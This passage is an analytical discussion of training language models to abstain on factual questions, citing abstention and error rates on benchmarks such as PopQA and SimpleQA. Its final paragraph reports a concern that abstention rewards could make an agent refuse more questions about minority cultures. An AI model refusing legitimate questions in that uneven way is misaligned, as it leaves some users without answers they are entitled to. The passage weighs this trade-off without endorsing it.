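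The objection is strongest against a model that abstains indiscriminately. Qwen3-8B's training removed 44 wrong answers per hundred PopQA questions and only about 2 right ones, so its users would mostly lose false information. They may still find the assistant less satisfying, at least until they learn that an answer they relied on was false. An assistant could also offer an answer and label it as a guess, or use a search engine.

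Companies have already released models that abstain often. GPT-5-mini declines most SimpleQA questions, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience when it doesn't know the right one. These releases suggest that the commercial pressure to answer every question isn't overwhelming, though they don't prove that users like being told "I don't know".

Rewarding abstention may also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that their adaptive reward could make an agent refuse more questions about minority cultures and other subjects on which models are less reliable. People asking about these subjects would be told "not enough information" more often than people asking about famous ones. When a model guesses instead, both groups get answers, which hides the fact that the first group gets more false ones.
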